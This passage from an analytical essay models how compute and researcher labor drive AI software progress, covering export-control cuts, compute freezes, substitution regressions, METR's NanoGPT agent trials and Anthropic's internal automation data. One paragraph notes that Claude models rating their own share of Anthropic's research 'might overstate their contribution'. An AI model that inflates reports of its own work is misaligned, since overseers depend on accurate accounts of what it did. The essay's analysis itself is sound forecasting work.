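The multiplier form gives the largest slowdown because a cut reduces both the usefulness of existing ideas and the number of researchers, and the two exponents add up to 1.1, compared with 0.6 in Cobb-Douglas. The figure of 1.7 for a fixed minimum size assumes that human staff had been using half the experiment slots, so losing the first half of the chips would cause no slowdown.

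A forum commenter writing about the effect of export controls expects a fivefold cut in compute to make algorithmic progress about 2 times slower with human researchers and about 3.5 times slower once AI does all the research. For human researchers, the commenter assumes that progress varies with the square root of compute, which gives a factor of 2.2. Survey numbers from *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario, imply a slightly smaller exponent of 0.43, which gives a factor of 2.

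For automated researchers, the commenter assumes that a compute cut reduces how many can work in parallel, but not how fast or how well each one thinks. Extra parallel workers help less than faster ones, so the exponent on their number is 0.25. The combined factor is 5^0.75, or 3.3. The commenter raises this to 3.5 because scarce compute might also slow individual researchers and experiments might matter more after automation.

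These assumptions fit the Cobb-Douglas form with λ = 0.75 and γ = 2/3, so the best split would give experiments two thirds of the chips. The commenter thus expects compute to matter somewhat more than the illustrative values imply. But the estimate is based on judgments about small changes from today's mix of inputs, so it may not hold for a fivefold cut.

Restricting one use of compute does less damage than cutting the total if the company can move the chips to other uses. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59 percent. OpenAI reports that allocation to other models rose by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline.

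Moving chips between experiments and researchers can reduce the effect of a restriction in the same way. Suppose a rule cuts experiment compute to a fifth but lets the company run more automated researchers on the freed chips. Under Cobb-Douglas, starting from an even split, progress slows by a factor of 1.4, compared with 1.6 if those chips sit idle. With a fixed minimum experiment size, the extra researchers would have no experiments to run, and progress would slow by the full factor of 2.6.

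### A tenfold cut in the AI Futures Model

The cuts considered so far affect only research, but a company that loses chips also has less compute for training, so its models improve more slowly even when it finds the same algorithms. A developer of the AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, simulated both effects. The simulation cuts compute for experiments, automated researchers and training tenfold and holds it there, while the comparison case holds compute at its original level. Going from one level of AI capability to another takes about 6 times as long after the cut, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8.

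The developer first had to change how the model measures capability. Several forecasting models, including GATE, multiply today's software efficiency by all the training compute a company has ever used. This causes trouble after a sudden cut. If an analyst cuts the accumulated compute tenfold, the company appears to lose training it has already done. If the analyst leaves it alone, every new algorithm improves training runs that ended years ago. The modified version avoids both problems:

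dC/dt = A · T

T is now the training compute used per year, and C is the running total, with each unit of compute weighted by the quality of the software when it was used. New algorithms make future training more effective but don't improve past training.

Dividing by C gives capability's growth rate, A · T / C. A tenfold cut in T therefore immediately cuts this rate tenfold. The company still has its existing models and keeps finding better algorithms, so the rate then recovers until C is growing as fast as A.

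The model's equation for software is close to the growth-rate form of Jones's equation, with research effort divided by a term that corresponds to A^(1−φ). Let e be the percentage by which 1 percent more compute speeds up research, and let N be the overall slowdown. A company with a tenth of the training compute that takes N times as long needs software 10/N times as efficient to reach the same capability. Finding that better software is harder, so:

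N = 10^e · (10/N)^(1−φ)

N = 10^((e+1−φ)/(2−φ))

If φ is 1, the growth rate doesn't fall as A rises, and N equals the slowdown in research, 10^e. If ideas get harder to find extremely quickly, N approaches the full factor of 10, because extra software can't make up for the missing training compute.

In the illustrative case with automated researchers, e is 0.6 and φ is 0.5. The cut to research would by itself slow progress 4-fold, and the cut to training would raise that to 5.4-fold. This assumes that automated researchers are equally productive whenever the companies' models are equally capable.

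The developers estimated the response to experiment compute by polling AI researchers. They currently assume that ten times as much experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, which makes e about 0.4. With that value, the formula gives a 6-fold slowdown only if φ is about −0.7, which means the difficulty of finding ideas grows much faster than in the illustrative case. A larger e would also increase the slowdown, and is plausible after automation, when the model treats experiment compute as the main bottleneck on research.

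Polls are a fairly weak basis for this number, since few researchers have experienced a tenfold cut. The developers' largest source of uncertainty is the current rate of software progress. The timing of the cut matters less. The slowdown ranges from 5.2 to about 6 for cuts at different capability levels, and is about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI automates coding.

The simulation also treats all training as one continuous run. In practice, a new architecture may force a company to start training from scratch, which takes far longer with a tenth of the compute. The true slowdown could therefore be somewhat larger.

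Some independent evidence supports giving training compute its own role. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. In both, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the relationship was about the same even though the families used different algorithms.

### Freezing compute instead of cutting it

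A freeze on compute growth has no effect at first, but its effect builds with each year of growth the company misses. In a related run of the AI Futures Model, experiment and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027. An automated coder, an AI system that can take over a company's coding work, then arrives in 2039 instead of 2030. The wait from the start of the freeze grows from about three years to twelve, a 4-fold slowdown. Getting from an automated coder to superintelligence takes well over five years instead of 1.33.

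A rough calculation explains most of the delay. In the model, growth in experiment compute accounts for about 70 percent of the growth in research effort, and growth in human staff accounts for the other 30 percent. Without new chips, the rate of software progress gradually falls toward 30 percent of what it would otherwise have been, and averages about 50 percent over the twelve years. The loss of growth in training compute roughly doubles the slowdown, from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4.

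The effect depends heavily on when the freeze starts. If it starts in 2029, the automated coder arrives in March 2031, after 2.2 years instead of 1.2. This slowdown is less than 2-fold because by 2029 the company already has most of the chips it would have used to reach that point. The freeze still slows the next step considerably, from 1.33 years to about four.

The 2030 baseline may already be out of date. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If an automated coder is that close, a freeze at the start of 2027 would act more like the later freeze. It would have little effect on when the automated coder arrives and a larger effect on the progress that follows.

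## What the evidence says about which equation fits

For about a decade, AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so their history provides little evidence about what would happen if the number of researchers multiplied while the chips stayed the same. Equations with very different predictions for that case can fit the past equally well.

### One history, several equations

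Ho and Whitfill assembled growth rates for the period since late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Software efficiency tripled each year (a log growth rate of about 1.1), while OpenAI's spending on compute rose 3.7-fold (1.3) and its staff 2.3-fold (0.85).

Take the general power law, in which the flow of new ideas is proportional to A^φ · E^e · L^l. If software grows at a steady rate, and experiment compute grew as fast as total spending, these figures require only that:

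1.1 · (1−φ) = 1.3 · e + 0.85 · l

This is a single equation with three unknown exponents. Even with φ set to 0.5, very different combinations satisfy it:

| What drives progress | Exponent on compute, e | Exponent on researchers, l | Speed-up from 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers only | 0 | 0.65 | 87 |
| Both equally | 0.26 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| Compute only | 0.42 | 0 | none |

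Each row of the table reproduces the yearly tripling of software efficiency, so the tripling can't show which row is correct. Economists call this an identification problem. An equation with a fixed minimum experiment size also fits, provided that companies always had experiment slots to spare. Under that equation, if half the slots are free today, a thousandfold increase in researchers gives a 1.6-fold speed-up.

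The growth rates limit the possible parameter values in the multiplier form, where compute's exponent can't be smaller than φ. Compute grew so quickly that φ can be at most about 0.46 in this form. If λ can't exceed 1, self-sustaining acceleration would require φ to be between 0 and 0.16 and λ to be above 0.84, so researchers could duplicate little of each other's work.

The same figures give the return to research, λ/(1−φ). Under steady growth, it equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Counting only staff as research effort gives 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is above the threshold of 1 for self-sustaining acceleration. Ho and Whitfill give compute a weight of about two thirds. With that weight, research effort grew by about 1.15 a year, and the return falls to 0.96. Under Cobb-Douglas, automation increases only the labor part of that effort, which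 has a weight of one third, so the return to compare with the threshold is about 0.3.

Counting published papers instead of staff and compute gave central estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide uncertainty. Multiplying these estimates by labor's weight of one third puts them all below 1 too.

### What budgets reveal about the compute share

The weight of two thirds is inferred from how companies divide their spending. If a company minimizes its costs, the last dollar it spends on chips must add as much to research effort as the last dollar it spends on staff. Suppose it spends $200 million on compute and $100 million on researchers. Moving $1 million from researchers to compute increases compute by 0.5 percent and reduces staff by 1 percent. At the cost-minimizing split these effects cancel, so 1 percent more compute must raise research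 effort twice as much as 1 percent more labor, which makes γ two thirds. Cunningham and colleagues show that, in general, each input's share of spending equals the percentage by which 1 percent more of it raises research effort.

OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries gives the γ of 0.59 mentioned earlier. Ho and Whitfill estimate about 0.75 when they count only researchers' pay, include equity and use a broader set of research costs. They use the average of the two figures, about 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues cite a separate estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which agrees with that average.

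Other reasonable ways of counting give quite different values. Whitfill and Wu assume that salaries are only 40 percent of total pay at AI companies, which would raise OpenAI's $700 million to $1.75 billion. The Epoch AI figures given earlier imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on experiments. The table combines these figures with the growth rates above.

| Compute counted | Pay counted | γ | Return to research effort | Return to labor alone |
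|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any amount | 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| $1 billion | $1.75 billion | 0.36 | 1.1 | 0.69 |
| $1 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Ho and Whitfill's average | Ho and Whitfill's average | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| $4.5 billion | $0.7 billion | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.12 |

Under Cobb-Douglas, acceleration is self-sustaining only if the value in the last column exceeds 1. With these growth rates, that requires γ to be below 0.16, and every estimate from actual budgets is at least twice that.

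The growth rate of software is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain, which covers only pretraining, but they also cite an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain for the whole process of building a model. At the tenfold rate and a γ of two thirds, the return to labor alone is only 0.67. Software would have to improve more than 30-fold a year for that return to exceed 1.

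Errors in measuring the inputs could raise or lower the estimated return to research effort. AI companies also use ideas from universities, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly, so including academic research would raise the estimate. But the compute figure measures spending in dollars. If each dollar bought 35 percent more computation every year, compute grew faster than spending, and the estimate would fall from 0.96 to about 0.82.

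The labor-only equation is therefore hard to reconcile with what companies buy, unless they waste most of what they spend on research chips. That is possible in principle, because budgets reflect managers' beliefs about the value of chips, which could be wrong. A more serious limitation is that a budget share gives γ only for today's mix of staff and compute. A Cobb-Douglas company and a CES company with a hard speed ceiling could have identical budgets this year. To tell them apart, an economist has to know how their budgets change when prices change.

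### Two regressions with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a total of 27 firm-years (one company in one year). Their method also relies on cost minimization. With w for the wage and p for the price of a unit of compute, a company that minimizes its costs chooses:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

The elasticity of substitution σ is the slope of a line. If companies buy much more compute per employee when it gets cheaper, the line is steep and σ is high. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant, so that a company that always used more compute than the others wouldn't distort the slope.

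The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for uncertainty in the underlying data. At that value, researchers and compute are strong substitutes. When the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages, a company uses about 380 times as much compute per employee. In the illustrative case, a thousandfold rise in researchers speeds up progress about 32-fold.

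Their other regression treats near-frontier experiments as the input instead of raw compute, which adds a term for training compute:

ln(E/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T

This time σ was estimated at −0.10, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers bring no immediate speed-up unless there are spare experiments for them to run.

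The result reverses because the two regressions use the same budgets but define what the money bought differently. Compute's share of spending rose over the decade. One regression measures compute in units whose price fell sharply relative to wages, so the rising share implies that companies were substituting toward compute as it got cheaper. The other measures it in experiments of near-frontier size, which became more expensive relative to wages because frontier training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Spending a larger share on something that is getting more expensive implies that companies find it hard to replace.

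Whitfill and Wu inferred research compute by assuming that every company in every year had the one-third ratio of research to training compute reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

Under this assumption, E is always T/3, so ln(E/L) equals ln T minus ln L, apart from a constant, and training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. Moving it to one side leaves a regression of headcount on training compute and relative prices, with no independent information about experiments. The second regression accounts for 98 percent of the variation partly because the same variable is on both sides. The first regression has a related problem, because it actually measures how training compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper.

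Whitfill and Wu also repeated both regressions with different samples and methods:

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |

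The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the fifth row is an exception. Its elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, where the speed ceiling applies, though the standard error of 0.10 makes it hard to distinguish from Cobb-Douglas. In the illustrative case, the ceiling is about 32 at an elasticity of 0.89, and there is no ceiling at 2.58. How economists calculate the price of a chip can therefore change whether the estimates imply that compute limits progress at all.

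Companies also had reasons to buy chips that had little to do with price. They came to believe that larger models would be better, and investors gave them the money to build such models. If chips became cheaper during the same years, the first regression counts purchases that companies would have made anyway as responses to price, which makes its estimate of σ too high. Local wages can't fully solve this problem because the most important change was in the demand for compute. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive, which seems right for the low estimate as well as the high one.

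### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value of σ. They ask how much each improvement in AI models currently increases research effort, whatever the equation behind it. Self-sustaining acceleration requires that:

return to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to software > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They take the third term from data on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmarks. A 1 percent increase in effective training compute adds about 0.065 points to the index, so gaining one point takes about 15 percent more compute. The loop then closes if one more point raises research effort by at least 15 percent, since that would eventually make software 15 percent more efficient and add the next point. For scale,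 Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

One estimate of the actual response comes from comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded.

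Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also measures people's productivity, while research effort depends on experiments too. With a compute share of two thirds, a fourfold rise in labor productivity increases research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point. The gap between 3 and 15 percent is much harder to close than the gap between 9 and 15.

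But the threshold could be too high. If software efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return to research is about 2.1, and each point would have to raise research effort by only 7 percent. The 9 percent estimate would then exceed the threshold. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Recent models have also probably helped researchers more per point than earlier ones did, which the average doesn't show.

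### Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

Direct experiments with AI agents avoid some of these problems, because an experimenter can record exactly how much labor and compute each agent uses. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of NanoGPT. They started from the 78th record in the NanoGPT speedrun, which already included some improvements made by AI agents. Each agent could use 32 GPUs at once and worked for up to five days.

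METR compared the agents with people using an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1 to 1.5 percent faster, roughly what a person achieves in one or two contributions. These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work. For Claude Opus 4.8, the horizon is $120 if a 1 percent gain costs $1,000 in human labor, and $14,400 if that gain costs $10,000.

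A shortage of compute is unlikely to be why the curve levels off here, although the speed ceiling in the CES equation would look similar. A NanoGPT run takes less than two minutes, the agents had plenty of GPUs, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution, most of them small changes to settings. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were good enough to include but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

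*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a better explanation. Improvements are like apples at different heights, and an agent can reach only the lower ones. If it can reach 30 percent of the remaining apples, a thousand copies will pick that 30 percent faster but still leave the other 70 percent. So although one agent may be worth as much as one human for a week, two agents aren't worth two humans. This undermines how all the equations measure labor, because L counts automated researchers in human equivalents, which is valid only if more of them can always substitute for more people. Each more capable generation of agents could reach higher, which would produce a series of jumps.

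Another Anthropic test fits this explanation. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company asked its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. The difference from NanoGPT is probably the starting point, since hundreds of hours of human work had already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the speedrun code.

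The NanoGPT figures also show how much γ can vary within a single problem. The two contributors METR interviewed produced 25 records between them, and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute. If the records took an average of 24 hours each, as they estimated for a sample of six, their time was worth about $90,000 at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, and compute was about 7 percent of the total cost. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For the agents, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs.

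If labor becomes cheap and σ is below 1, compute's share of the cost should rise, as it did here. But METR thinks its setup was inefficient, because the agents had constant access to the GPUs and little reason to conserve them. The comparison therefore can't establish a low σ, but it shows that a value of γ measured with human researchers may not apply to automated ones.

The human labor needed for a 1 percent gain stayed about the same while contributors cut the training time from three minutes to one and a half. Ideas were not getting harder to find over that range, so φ was close to 1. If φ stayed near 1, acceleration would be easy to sustain in any equation where extra researchers still help. METR doubts that the pattern holds over a wider range, and a doubling of speed is very small compared with the thousandfold gains that forecasts consider.

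### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on automation inside an AI company. It rates research tasks on a scale proposed by Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy.

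The index covers about 15,000 tasks that Anthropic sampled from its internal records. One Claude model investigated how staff carried out each task, and another assigned the rating. Because these are Anthropic's own models, they might overstate their contribution. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster the work leads to better models. If AI starts doing a quarter of the tasks but researchers still wait for the same experiments, the pace of progress may hardly change.

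METR examined the effect on progress in an 11-week review of Anthropic. It found that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for METR's overall judgment and reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

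METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the 1.9-fold overall acceleration, so software progress must have accelerated by more than that. Before the change, training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency about threefold, and both raised benchmark scores. If training compute kept growing at its old rate and the two contribute equally, software progress must have become about 3.1 times as fast. METR's wider range for the overall acceleration corresponds to a software speed-up between 1.7-fold and 5.7-fold.

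Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The next table shows the software speed-up that each equation gives if effective research labor rose 12-fold or only 6-fold. It uses the illustrative values and assumes that experiment compute kept growing as before.

| Equation | 12 times the labor | 6 times the labor |
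|---|---|---|
| Labor only, or multiplier | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Fixed minimum size, half the slots free | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Most of these results fall within or just below the range from METR's review. The central estimate of 3.1 favors the equations in which compute limits researchers less, but not strongly enough to exclude the others. A small change in γ, λ or the number of free slots would move any row into the range. The company may also have increased its experiment compute faster than before, and the statement about training compute doesn't rule that out.

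The measurements have weaknesses. Diario Popular reports that METR warns the benchmark index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The productivity figures come from informal Slack polls. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

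The 12-fold figure was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. By the labor-only version of the 15 percent test, that doubling would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the newer model scores less than about 4.5 points higher. With a compute share of two thirds, it would have to score less than 1.5 points higher. Outsiders can't apply the test without the scores of the unreleased models and a reliable measure of γ.

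METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. But Anthropic describes large-scale research progress as mostly a function of tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. Both can be true while compute keeps growing, but neither describes a company with a fixed number of chips and a thousand times as many researchers.

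### Tests that would separate the equations

The most direct test is to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and compute. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomized trials to estimate σ, and Ho and Whitfill suggest assigning compute budgets to researchers at random. Random assignment removes the link between staff and compute that makes the historical record hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues note that such trials would be expensive with human staff and suggest using AI labor instead. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

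The next table gives the speed-ups that the illustrative values imply for those three cases and for a hundredfold increase in labor. The speed-ups for the fixed minimum size apply if the company has no spare staff or slots.

| Equation | Twice the labor | Twice the compute | Twice both | 100 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier, δ = 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 2.1 | 16 |
| Cobb-Douglas | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
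| CES, ρ = −0.4 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Fixed minimum size | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

A survey about doublings could identify a fixed minimum size and give a decent estimate of γ. It would be almost useless for choosing between Cobb-Douglas and a CES function with a low ceiling, because their predictions differ by less than 2 percent and no manager can guess that accurately. If results typically vary between teams by a factor of about 1.6, a trial with doublings would need roughly 19,000 teams in each group to distinguish the two equations reliably, while a trial with a hundredfold increase in labor would need about 13.

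Only AI labor makes a hundredfold increase practical, but agents' progress may level off because they have used up the ideas within their reach, as Cunningham and Shetty describe, rather than because they lack compute for experiments. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding compute after progress levels off. If progress picks up again, experiments were the constraint; otherwise, the agents had probably run out of good ideas. The trial would also have to last long enough for teams to reorganize around their new resources, since a result from the first week would probably make σ look too low.

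Testing for a minimum experiment size requires experiments at several scales. An experimenter could give three groups of agents the same total compute, have them run experiments at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the target model's training compute, and then test each group's best ideas in a full-size run. If the gains shrink gradually with experiment size, a smooth function such as Cobb-Douglas describes the results reasonably well. If the gains vanish below some size, that size is an estimate of m. Repeating the test a year later with better algorithms would show whether m falls as software improves, which determines whether experiments that use less compute can sustain an acceleration.

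Anthropic has already seen why ideas that work at small scale need to be tested at full size. In April 2026, its agents worked on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent after 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute, but their solution didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. One case isn't enough to tell whether such failures are common, but a company could find out by recording every idea that it tests at small scale and later tries at full size, including the ones that fail.
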